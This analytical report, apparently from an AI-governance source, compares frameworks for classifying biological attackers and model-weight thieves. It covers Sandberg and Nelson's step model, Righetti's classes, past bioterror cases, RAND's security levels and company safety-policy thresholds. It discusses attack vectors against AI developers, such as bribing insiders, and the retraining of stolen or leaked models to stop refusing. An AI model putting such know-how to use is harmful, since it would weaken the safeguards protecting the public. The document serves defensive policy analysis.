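If she is right, a classification by skill should put practical experience ahead of qualifications. Three classes are enough to show the difference. A novice has no practical experience in the field. A sub-expert has trained in a laboratory but has not done the particular work the project needs. An expert has done that work, or something very close to it. The middle class helps prevent the common mistake of treating anyone with a doctorate in biology as an expert in all of biology. A scientist who moves to an unfamiliar organism or technique may know what should happen and still fail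 for months to make it happen.

Analysts disagree about how high the barrier is. Righetti contrasts Ouagrham-Gormley's book with a 2015 World Health Organization report that assesses the difficulty differently. He also draws on a 2018 US National Academies study to judge that science graduates would find the skills hard, but not impossible, to acquire. Where the line between novice and sub-expert falls depends on this disagreement. The difference is time spent learning if a determined graduate can learn the work in a year, but access to a mentor if almost nobody can learn it without one.

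### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Ranking actors by skill does not show which class is most dangerous, because the least skilled are by far the most numerous. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple mathematical model to compare the effects of skill and numbers. They describe an attack as a chain of steps in which failure at any step ends the attempt. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quotes the steps, which run from a malicious or misguided intention, through an idea, biological data and a physical organism, to testing and release.

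The model makes two assumptions about "power", a single quantity that combines an actor's abilities and resources. First, the number of actors falls steeply as power rises, following a power law in which each tenfold increase in power divides the number of actors by the same factor. Second, an actor's chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from almost zero for the weakest actors to almost 100% for the strongest.

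A version with only two classes shows how the reasoning works. Suppose there are *W* weak actors, each with a chance *w* of passing any one step, and *S* strong actors, each with a chance *s*. If the steps are independent and there are *N* of them, one weak actor completes the chain with probability *w*ᴺ. All the weak actors together can expect *W* × *w*ᴺ successes, and the strong actors *S* × *s*ᴺ. The weak class therefore produces more successes only if

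*W* / *S* > (*s* / *w*)ᴺ

The left side is the weak actors' advantage in numbers, which stays the same regardless of the number of steps, while the right side is the strong actors' advantage in skill, which multiplies with every step. The table uses invented figures of 100,000 weak actors with a 10% chance of success at each step and 10 strong actors with a 90% chance, assuming all of them try.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
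|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 5.3 |

If an attack takes six steps, a successful attacker is about 53 times as likely to be strong as weak. Cutting the number of steps to four makes a weak attacker more likely than a strong one and triples the expected number of successful attacks. The full model shows the same pattern. *Who Should We Fear More* concludes that the perpetrator of an attack is probably a powerful actor, even though weak actors are much more numerous, but that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls. A technology that removed a step would therefore change the kind of attacker to worry about as well as the number of attacks.

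Steps also differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest step limits an actor most. A probability cannot rise above one, so easier steps have less room to improve. Suppose an actor has a 50% chance at each of four steps and a 1% chance at a fifth, so the overall chance is 1 in 1,600. Making all four easier steps certain would raise this to 1 in 100, a sixteenfold gain, while making only the hard step certain would raise it to 1 in 16, a hundredfold gain.

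*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) applies a six-step version of the chain to AI. It provisionally rates the barriers to forming an intention, making a plan and obtaining biological data as mostly low, and the barriers to the physical work as mostly high. On these ratings, AI would matter most if it helped with the physical steps. The paper judged that AI tools were not yet mature enough to replace any step reliably. It also found that the data needed to estimate the probability of each step did not exist, so the ratings rest on expert judgement.

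The two-class version shows some weaknesses in this kind of model. Power probably does not help with the first step, forming the intention, since a well-equipped laboratory does not make its owner more malicious. If both classes are equally likely to form the intention, the stronger class has an advantage in only five of the six steps, and its lead in the invented example drops from about 53:1 to about 6:1.

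Treating everyone in a class as identical causes a larger error, because it can miss most of the risk from that class. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 weak actors are much better than the rest, with a 50% chance at each step, while the class average stays at 10%. With six steps, those 1,000 people can expect about 16 successes. That is three times as many as the strong actors, although the table gave the whole weak class only 0.1.

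### One very hard step, or several moderate ones

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that only a deliberate, highly resourced actor could develop a new organism able to spread across the world, so the number of weak actors hardly matters. He reasons that how such an organism behaves outside a laboratory depends mostly on the environment, so nobody can calculate it from the design, and finding out takes slow, expensive testing. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than any earlier one, and he expects neither AI nor better biotechnology to change that.

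Montague presents his argument as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says found that the many weak actors make up most of the danger. Their abstract reports nearly the opposite for a long chain, so the two papers are closer than he suggests. All three researchers expect powerful actors to dominate when the chain is hard enough, but they differ over whether technology could make the chain easy enough for weak actors to overtake them.

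His estimate of the difficulty comes from argument rather than measurement, and it applies only to new agents with global effects, which excludes every biological attack so far. Many of the biology and biosecurity experts Righetti interviewed, however, emphasised that no single technical step would block every attempt. They described several imperfect layers of defence, where removing one raises the risk somewhat and removing two can raise it much more.

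Policy views divide along the same line. Montague would put less effort into controlling access for large numbers of people and more into intelligence work that could detect a big programme. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the risk to numerous non-state actors who would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available. It recommends making access harder for poorly resourced actors. The essay considers a future in which the tools have spread, but Montague argues that this will not happen for the worst agents.

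### Classes with people, facilities and budgets

"Weak" and "strong" are too vague for testing an AI system, so later schemes describe the actors more fully. A 2024 report on AI and biological misuse, written by Rose and colleagues for the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, sorts actors into four classes by their capabilities and resources. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) draws on that classification.

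Righetti uses five classes and gives figures for each.

| Class | People | Facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1–5, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic home set-up | $10,000–$1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1–5, with doctorates in a relevant field | Possible access to a university facility | $10,000–$1 million |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of people with relevant doctorates | Moderately sophisticated | $1 million–$100 million |
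| Moderately capable group | More than tens of people with relevant doctorates, plausibly with state links | Purpose-built | $10 million–$1 billion |
| Highly capable group | A world-class team from industry and universities, probably with state links | State of the art | Over $100 million, up to $10 billion |

The lowest two classes have the same size and budget, so only education and access to a laboratory separate them. The budgets of the higher classes overlap. A group with $50 million could belong to either of two classes, and so could one with $500 million, so an analyst has to classify such groups by their staff and buildings. This is sensible if skill matters more than money, but it means that the budget column describes each class without determining which groups belong to it.

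The scheme has gaps as well as overlaps. A group of ten people without doctorates is too large for the lowest class and hardly fits the description of the third. A doctorate is also a rough proxy for tacit knowledge. A sub-expert and an expert may hold the same degree, in which case Righetti's table would class both as highly skilled individuals.

Righetti concentrates on individuals and groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. He does so because a biological agent that spreads could kill far more people than most other weapons, and because AI has the most room to help the actors who are least able to succeed today. He warns that an estimate limited to these actors, such as his numerical model of the lower classes, is better read as a minimum for the total biological risk, because it leaves out whatever AI might do for the most capable actors.

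### What the attackers of the past achieved

Classes like these should relate to what past attackers managed to do, and the best-known cases cover most of the range. The spending figures in the table are estimates that Righetti collects from other authors. They are only a rough guide to scale because they cover different periods, and the only figure he says he adjusted for inflation is the one for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult.

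| Case | Estimated spending | Who did the work | Result with biological agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneesh movement, United States, 1984 | No estimate | About a dozen members of a religious community, led by a nurse | 751 people ill, no deaths |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, early 1990s | $60 million, including chemical weapons | A small team under a former doctoral student | No known deaths |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | No estimate | One government scientist, according to the FBI | 5 deaths, 17 others ill |
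| South Africa, 1980s and early 1990s | $30 million | State programme | Poisons for assassination, no weapon for mass use |
| Iraq, to 1991 | $80 million | State programme | Filled weapons, never used |
| United States, to 1969 | $700 million | State programme | Tested weapons and a stockpile, never used in war |
| Soviet Union, to the early 1990s | $35 billion | State programme with tens of thousands of staff | Large arsenal, no confirmed use in war |

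Aum Shinrikyo is the hardest case for ranking attackers by money. Its spending falls between South Africa's and Iraq's, so the cult and both states could fit into the same two classes under Righetti's budget ranges. The cult drew on a fortune of between $500 million and $2 billion. Adjusted for inflation, it spent more than sixty times the roughly $900,000 that al-Qaeda spent on the attacks of 11 September 2001, but its attempts with biological agents harmed nobody as far as anyone knows.

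Money and scientific training were not enough for the cult's biological weapons programme to succeed, but its chemical weapons programme makes that failure harder to interpret. In 1995 Aum released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring many more. Both programmes had the same leader, wealth and secrecy, yet whatever held the biologists back did not stop the chemists to the same degree. A single tier for the whole organisation would therefore misclassify at least one of its programmes.

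The anthrax letters killed five people, and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory, had sent them alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In Righetti's scheme he would be a highly skilled individual, one class below a group like Aum, yet the letters did more harm than Aum's biological attacks. He had spent much of his career working on anthrax vaccines, which would make him an expert, whereas Seiichi Endo, who led Aum's biological work, looks more like a sub-expert. Endo left a doctoral course at Kyoto University to join the cult and never finished the degree, although some accounts credit him with one.

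No court ever tested the FBI's accusation against Ivins, which weakens the case as evidence. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the material in the letters came from. If the FBI was wrong, analysts can learn much less about lone experts from their best example of one succeeding.

The Rajneesh attack, which was meant to keep local people from voting in an election, fits the classes worst of all. The attackers had no research scientists, yet they made 751 people ill, far more than either Aum's biologists or the anthrax letters did. They succeeded partly because they attempted something much easier. An attacker with modest aims faces fewer and easier steps in the risk chain, and weak actors do best under those conditions. A tier therefore means little unless analysts also specify which attack its members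 are attempting.

Among the states, spending does track the scale of what they built. The Soviet Union outspent the United States by about fifty to one and built a far larger programme. The military value of that spending is less clear. Ouagrham-Gormley studied all four state programmes along with Aum's and concluded that each achieved less than its resources would suggest. The Soviet programme is known to have killed dozens of people only once, when an accidental leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 Soviet citizens.

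Casualties are a poor measure of what a state can do, because governments may build weapons and decide not to use them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) thinks states remain unlikely to mount large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Rhodesia is a partial exception. Righetti cites an account of how its combined chemical and biological weapons programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s. Rhodesia had far fewer resources than the Soviet Union but deliberately killed many more people with such weapons.

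### Money, expertise, access or organisation?

Money explains least about the smaller attackers. Aum spent it on buildings and equipment, but the two attacks that hurt people were cheap. For states, money seems to determine the size of a programme and how long it can survive failures, which is an advantage when the work involves a lot of trial and error.

Expertise explains more, provided it means experience with the particular work. It would explain the difference between Ivins and Endo, who both had scientific training, because only Ivins had spent years working on the disease in question. But it does not explain the Rajneesh attack, and by this account the large state programmes, with hundreds of experienced scientists, should have had fewer difficulties than they did.

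Access is easy to overlook because it usually comes with expertise. An insider has a working laboratory, experienced colleagues and a legitimate reason to be there, while an outsider would have to arrange all of these in secret. Righetti's table includes access only as "possible" access to a university facility, so it puts a scientist with a laboratory in the same class as one who lost a job last year. Cybersecurity schemes treat access more carefully. Sandia's matrix rates it separately, and the Common Criteria give access more points than expertise when access is difficult to obtain.

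Ouagrham-Gormley's own explanation is organisation. People with different skills need to learn from one another in a large project, and secrecy hinders this by keeping teams apart, hiding mistakes from managers and making it risky to ask for outside help. Aum had these problems in an extreme form, and its members could not safely contradict their leader. Her account also suggests why one person might outperform a group. A lone expert does not need to coordinate with anyone and has no colleague who might reveal the plan, although working alone also limits how ambitious the project can be.

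Organisation is probably the best single explanation for why rich programmes disappointed, while experience and access together probably best explain why one insider apparently succeeded. But these explanations cannot be properly separated using the cases in the table. Rating each of the four attributes as high or low gives sixteen possible kinds of attacker, and the table has only seven cases, several of them alike. It has no well-organised group without experts and no well-funded expert outsider working alone, which are the cases needed to show which attribute matters.

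### Whether the skill barrier is falling

Predictions that amateurs would soon overcome the barrier predate today's AI. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) traces them to a 2003 article claiming that home molecular laboratories were not far off, and to a 2008 warning that almost anyone might one day create new organisms in a garage. The arms control expert Jonathan Tucker expected commercial kits to make the tools easier for amateurs to get. The 2014 paper treats the idea that amateur biology equips bioterrorists as a myth. No known attack has come from a garage laboratory in the two decades since the first of these predictions, which is a reason to be cautious about newer ones.

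The newer versions have a kind of evidence that the earlier ones lacked. Zhang reports that OpenAI tested several AI models in 2025 on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The best, including some that anyone could download, scored within five percentage points of the company's estimate for human experts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a survey in which 46 experts in biosecurity and biology predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030. Later testing found that it already had, and models have improved since.

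A written question can test only knowledge that someone has put into words, so high scores suggest that AI is supplying what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, the unwritten advice a beginner would otherwise get from a mentor. Such advice was a substantial part of what the laboratories in Collins's laser study were missing. The scores do not show that a user has the manual skill to follow the advice, or that a novice can describe a failed experiment well enough to get useful advice about it.

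Automation could reduce the hands-on skill needed to make a biological weapon. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-Enabled Biological Threats* discusses a RAND exercise in which language models gave no detailed instructions for making a weapon but did provide guidance and context on planning. The paper concludes that AI might not transform the threat but could erode the barrier of tacit knowledge, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. If a machine does the delicate work, its operator no longer needs that skill but does need access to the machine, so part of the barrier would move from expertise to access.

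Experimental evidence of a large effect was slow to appear. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds that controlled studies following a 2023 US government order gave limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do with the internet, and that the gain may depend on the user's expertise. Many of those studies used models much weaker than current ones, so they are better evidence about 2023 and 2024 than about today. Laboratory trials with novices test the effect more directly because participants have to do the work as well as describe it.

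The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Those who stress tacit knowledge are mostly thinking of a complete weapons programme, where physical skill and teamwork matter at every stage, while those who think the barrier is falling point to advice and troubleshooting, where there is strong evidence that AI helps. Both can be right if AI moves many novices part of the way to sub-expert level but leaves the step from sub-expert to expert about as hard as before. That partial gain might be enough for a simple attack, as the Rajneesh case suggests. Batalis adds in *AI and Biorisk*, a Georgetown University briefing, that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI, so the barrier was never complete.

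### How far a handful of cases can support a boundary

Most of the evidence about what non-state attackers can do comes from three cases, and some analysts would count fewer. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018) reports that Swiss life scientists count one large-scale incident of research-related misuse, the anthrax letters.

So few cases can establish little. Suppose five groups tried to carry out an attack and failed, while one insider tried and succeeded. If class had no effect, the single success would still fall to the insider one time in six. At the usual 95% standard, five failures out of five are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%, and one success out of one with a rate as low as 5%. The data would therefore be compatible with groups being nine times as likely to succeed as insiders.

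The real record is less informative than this example. Aum attacked several times, but the same people made each attempt with the same weaknesses, so the attempts count as little more than one. Nobody knows how many others began a project and gave up, or failed without anyone noticing. Analysts have a reasonable count of successes but not of attempts, so they can't reliably estimate the success rate of a class.

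A precise-looking estimate can rest on little data. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) includes an extrapolation that it describes as naive. Past terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons suggest that an attack becomes about three times less likely for each tenfold increase in deaths. Continuing the pattern gives a probability of 0.000014 that an attack kills more than five billion people. The calculation is correct, but it extends a pattern from attacks with at most thousands of casualties to one at least hundreds of thousands of times larger, and it assumes that both would involve the same kinds of attackers and weapons.

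Tier boundaries have the same problem on a smaller scale. Righetti's lone-actor class allows up to five people, which excludes Aum, but no evidence shows that a group of six behaves differently from a group of five. Raising the limit to twelve could bring the Rajneesh attackers into the lowest class, which would then contain the attack that made the most people ill. Nor does any past case show that something changes at $1 million or when a student receives a doctorate.

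A boundary can still be a useful convention. Two laboratories that both define a novice as someone with no more than an undergraduate degree can compare their results, whether or not the degree marks a real change in ability. It is a mistake to treat the convention as a finding, for example by assuming that an AI system is safe because it helps only people below the boundary. A developer can check whether a conclusion about the system depends on the boundary by moving it, say from a bachelor's degree to a master's, or from five people to ten. If the conclusion changes, there are too few historical cases to show which boundary was right.

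## Which attackers should an AI developer protect its models from?

Biosecurity classifications describe people who might use an AI system to cause harm elsewhere. An AI developer must also consider people who would attack the developer to steal its model. The most obvious target is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse.

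### Five classes of operation

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and five colleagues sort possible thieves into five operational capacity (OC) classes. They define each class by the size, skill, budget and working time of a comparable team.

| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
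| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, spying, physical operations and other work | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
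| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes rank operations rather than organisations, so one state can appear in several of them. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a handful of top priorities. A top-tier state that sends an ordinary phishing email is awkward to place in the Defense Science Board's tiers, but on RAND's scale the email can belong to a low-class operation. The budget covers only the operation, so a state that has already built its tools can do far more with $10 million than a newcomer could.

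OC3 fits RAND's ranking least well. RAND says each class includes all the capacities of the classes below it, but an OC3 insider may have less money and hacking skill than an OC2 professional. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the defences only partly overlap. A developer that claims protection against OC3 is therefore making separate claims about crime syndicates and about insiders, such as senior researchers.

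### From attack vectors to security levels

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, distinct ways to get closer to the weights, and estimated which classes of attacker could use each one. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They asked experts to score the vectors, invited criticism of draft scores, and held in-person workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the published scores are rough averages.

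A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. Success means only that the attack helps the thief get closer to the weights. The assumed target is an average technology company with ordinary protection, so the scores are not estimates of how often someone would steal a model from a leading AI developer.

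For example, RAND gives the vector "bribes and cooperation" a score of 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Each security level matches an attacker class, and defences against a vector start at the lowest level whose class scores above 1. For bribery, that is the third level, where a developer reduces the number of people who can access the weights, requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and runs a programme to detect insider threats.

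RAND (2024) defines five security levels (SL) in this way, one for each class. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The last column shows how many vectors first score above 1 at that class, based on RAND's scores.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | New vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Standard security products, multifactor login, access records | 10 |
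| SL2 | OC2 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | 5 |
| SL3 | OC3 | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of security | 14 |
| SL4 | OC4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers | 8 |
| SL5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers | 1 |

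SL5 adds only one new attack vector, a military takeover. Most of the difference between SL4 and SL5 comes from OC5 attackers succeeding more often with methods that OC4 attackers can already use. For example, OC5 attackers have an estimated 60–80% chance of getting into a network with no outside connection, compared with 20–40% for OC4 attackers. The scoring rule alone could not have produced SL5, and RAND settled much of the detail through further rounds of consultation.

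The rule also makes a score of 1 look safer than it is. If an attack has a 10% chance of success and ten groups try it independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Bribery is again a problem. Lapsus$, the loose group that included teenagers, offered to pay insiders for access. An analyst who judged the group by its technical skill might place it in OC2, and a developer that then stopped at SL2 would have few defences against bribery, one of the group's main methods.

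The scores reflect both ability and willingness, because RAND asked whether an attacker could succeed and whether it would accept the cost and risk of the attack. It is also unclear what RAND means by a typical attacker. A note to the scores refers to an arbitrary member of each class, while the accompanying explanation refers to the member most capable of the attack being scored. The difference could be large for OC3, which includes both insiders and crime syndicates, because they are good at different things.

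Experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, whose best operations often remain secret. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed over how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. SL1 and SL2 therefore have firmer support than SL4 and SL5.

### Knowledge that fits in a conversation

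A developer's methods can be as valuable as its models' weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the scheme to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build. They estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief who gained a year's worth of progress could do the same work with roughly a third of the computing power.

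The researchers kept the five OC classes and identified 44 attack vectors with help from 20 experts. Six are new and specific to insights, including overheard or observed work, former employees, and conversations meant to draw out information. The researchers also dropped some of the original 38 vectors, such as password cracking, and added or divided others, so the 44 are not simply the original 38 plus these six.

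Knowledge of training methods is harder to protect than model weights, partly because it takes up much less space. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying them out would take 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. A two-page description of a new training method could be sent in a fraction of a second, or a researcher could memorise it. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but the researchers who use a method have to know it, and their notes, code and messages create more copies.

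Several routes to this knowledge are open even to OC1 attackers, usually because someone on the defender's side has made a mistake, such as leaving a password exposed. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) make the divisions progressively stricter:

- ISL1 mostly carries over the basic protections for weights.
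- At ISL2, staff share sensitive research only with the teams that need it.
- ISL3 introduces formal compartments and closer monitoring of insiders.
- ISL4 separates compartments with encryption and restricts staff travel and remote work.
- At ISL5, nobody works across the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to live on site.

These restrictions slow research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The experts mostly agreed that strict protection would be costly, but disagreed about whether it would be worth it. Those from traditional cybersecurity also questioned some of the physical measures, such as soundproofed rooms, that most of the experts from intelligence work considered essential. Since an organisation may value its weights and methods differently, it could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods.

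A stolen method is also harder to use than stolen weights, which are a finished product. Applying the method takes computers, data and engineers, though a thief without these might still sell it to someone who has them.

### Who has adopted the scheme

RAND did not intend the levels as a compliance standard, but companies soon used them to set targets. Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to the capability thresholds in its safety framework. In April 2026 it raised the recommendation for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND puts both groups in OC3, so the company appears to be trying to stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, without adopting the SL3 label.

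More AI developers are concerned about theft than use RAND's scale. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies and identifies weight security as a common element. Two companies can both promise to protect their weights but mean protection from very different attackers.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must say which attackers their security should stop. The list must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which is close to OC3. METR (2025) has published a template policy based mainly on the Code, with separate parts for security and for other safety measures.

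RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still expected the equivalent level for insights to take years of preparation. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways to improve developers' security, from self-regulation to legally enforced standards. It concluded that government enforcement offered the best prospect of protection against states, though at the highest cost to industry. That conclusion rests on interviews and comparisons with sectors such as nuclear power, since no such system for AI existed to study.

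### The thief and the user

An OC class describes someone's ability to steal a model, not their ability to do harm with it. A novice can ask a public chatbot for dangerous advice without stealing anything. A leading state could steal the model but might already have weapons experts who are better than it. If a company says that its security will stop terrorists, it means that they could not steal the weights, but they might still be able to open an account and use the model.

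Developers use separate defences against theft and misuse. In 2024, Google DeepMind called these security mitigations, which prevent theft, and deployment mitigations, which control what users can do with a model. Deployment mitigations include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and watching for suspicious use. A thief can run the model without these controls, so theft can also lead to misuse. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore defines misuse to include harm from stolen models as well as from models the company offers to the public.

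Google DeepMind has argued that the people who would gain most from a model's help with biological or chemical weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. If so, moderate security may be enough even for a model that could give such help. The argument is plausible for the weakest actors, the lone individuals and small groups in Righetti's lowest classes. They may have some money, but studying biology doesn't teach them how to break into a well-defended company.

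It is weaker for a group like Aum Shinrikyo. The cult spent far more on its weapons than the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation. It also had computing skills. In 2000, Japanese police found that software firms linked to the cult had worked for the country's Defence Agency and dozens of companies, many of which did not know who their subcontractors were. So although the cult failed at biology, it could have been well placed to steal a model that might have helped it.

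Insiders are another exception, because they can steal a model with little money or hacking skill. One employee who sympathised with a violent group could give it a model that its members could not steal themselves. Google DeepMind's move to "2+" addresses both exceptions by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups.

The argument also depends on knowing who would gain most from a stolen model. Novices would be bad at stealing a model that mainly helped them, but one that helped experts do something new might most benefit state programmes, some of which can mount OC4 or OC5 operations. In its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes its estimates of harm from chemical, biological and similar weapons as highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

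### When the thief passes the model on

Even if the most dangerous users could never steal a model, someone else might steal it and pass it to them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a violent group has a 1% chance of stealing a model in a given year. A crime syndicate has a 10% chance, and if it succeeds, the model has a 30% chance of reaching the violent group through a sale or a public leak. If the two thefts are independent, the group has about a 4% chance of obtaining the model. A developer that considered only the group's own hacking skill would miss the roughly three-quarters of that risk that comes from the syndicate.

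The chance of resale depends on the thief's motives. A state that stole a model for an advantage over its rivals would lose some of that advantage by publishing it, and might also reveal the theft. Criminals have more reason to sell the model, or to threaten to publish it unless the developer pays. But states can fail to keep their secrets, as the Shadow Brokers leak showed.

Models have already leaked through people with legitimate access, who needed no hacking skill. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared it with approved researchers. The following year, the head of the French company Mistral said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models.

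Obtaining the weights is the biggest obstacle to using a model, but once a model has leaked, someone else has already done this. Running it can then be cheap. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). At half a cent, the $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation would pay for about 150 million words. A private user would probably pay more than a large company that shares its computers among many customers, but would still avoid the enormous cost of training the model.

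A capable thief might sell stolen weights to someone who could never have stolen or trained a model. Stolen training methods would tend to go the other way, since a poorly resourced thief might sell one to a company or state with the computers to use it. In both cases, the thief's OC class is a poor guide to who ends up with what was stolen.

### When the developer releases the weights

A developer can also publish the weights, making the model open-weight. The model's abilities stay the same, but people no longer need to steal it, pay for it or get the developer's approval to use it. As RAND points out, protecting the developer's own copies then serves no purpose, because anyone can download the weights.

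The change matters most to people the developer's controls had held back. Someone whose account the company had closed could now run the model privately, and an engineer could retrain it to stop refusing certain requests. A novice might need help to do either, but could use a modified version that someone else had shared. The developer could no longer monitor misuse or withdraw the model. On the other hand, independent researchers could study it closely, and small companies could adapt it for uses the developer had never considered.

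The risk added by releasing a model depends on which models are already available. The NTIA, a US government agency, considered such marginal risks and benefits in its report on open weights. If an equally capable open model already exists, publishing another may add little risk. This also weakens the case for expensive protection of a closed model with similar abilities. Some of the benefit of preventing theft may last only until someone releases an equivalent open model.

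Google DeepMind's framework allows for both considerations. The company can accept less than the recommended security if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks, or if its protection at least matches that of other models with similar capabilities or risks. The second exception is reasonable for one company, since a thief can steal the least protected model instead. But if every developer used it, each could justify weak security by pointing to the others. The company says its precautions will protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provide similar protection.

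## Which attackers do AI safety policies name?

Most people who might misuse an AI model don't need to steal it, because they can open an account. Developers deal with this risk mainly through published safety policies. These policies set capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. To set a useful threshold for misuse, a company has to decide who the attacker is, how much help from the model counts, and what it will do once a model can give that help.

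The policies change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework that contains these thresholds. OpenAI still used its existing top cyber threshold to classify a new model in September.

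### Novices with known weapons, experts with new ones

The table shows how five companies describe attackers. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are based on Zhang's survey of twelve developers' policies as they stood on 21 April 2026.

| Company and version | Biology and chemistry: weaker attacker | Biology and chemistry: stronger attacker | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | No threshold |
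| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | An expert | Thresholds describe the operation and the target |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (September 2025) | "Low to medium resourced actors" | No separate level | Threshold describes the harm; the policy also mentions well-resourced states |
| Meta, 2.0 (April 2026) | People of low or moderate skill, including small cells | Highly skilled people, including well-resourced groups | Threshold describes work that would take expert teams a month or more |
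| Microsoft (February 2025) | Medium-skilled people, for example with a science or engineering education | Experts with PhD-level education in a related field | Low-skilled people up to well-resourced experts |

Four of the five policies separate a weaker attacker from a stronger one in biology and chemistry. Anthropic and OpenAI also pair each attacker with a different kind of weapon. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The higher threshold covers new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can do the work of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

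OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also distinguishes novices from experts. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model can also reach Critical by carrying out the whole process through connected laboratory equipment without human intervention, in which case the user's skill doesn't matter.

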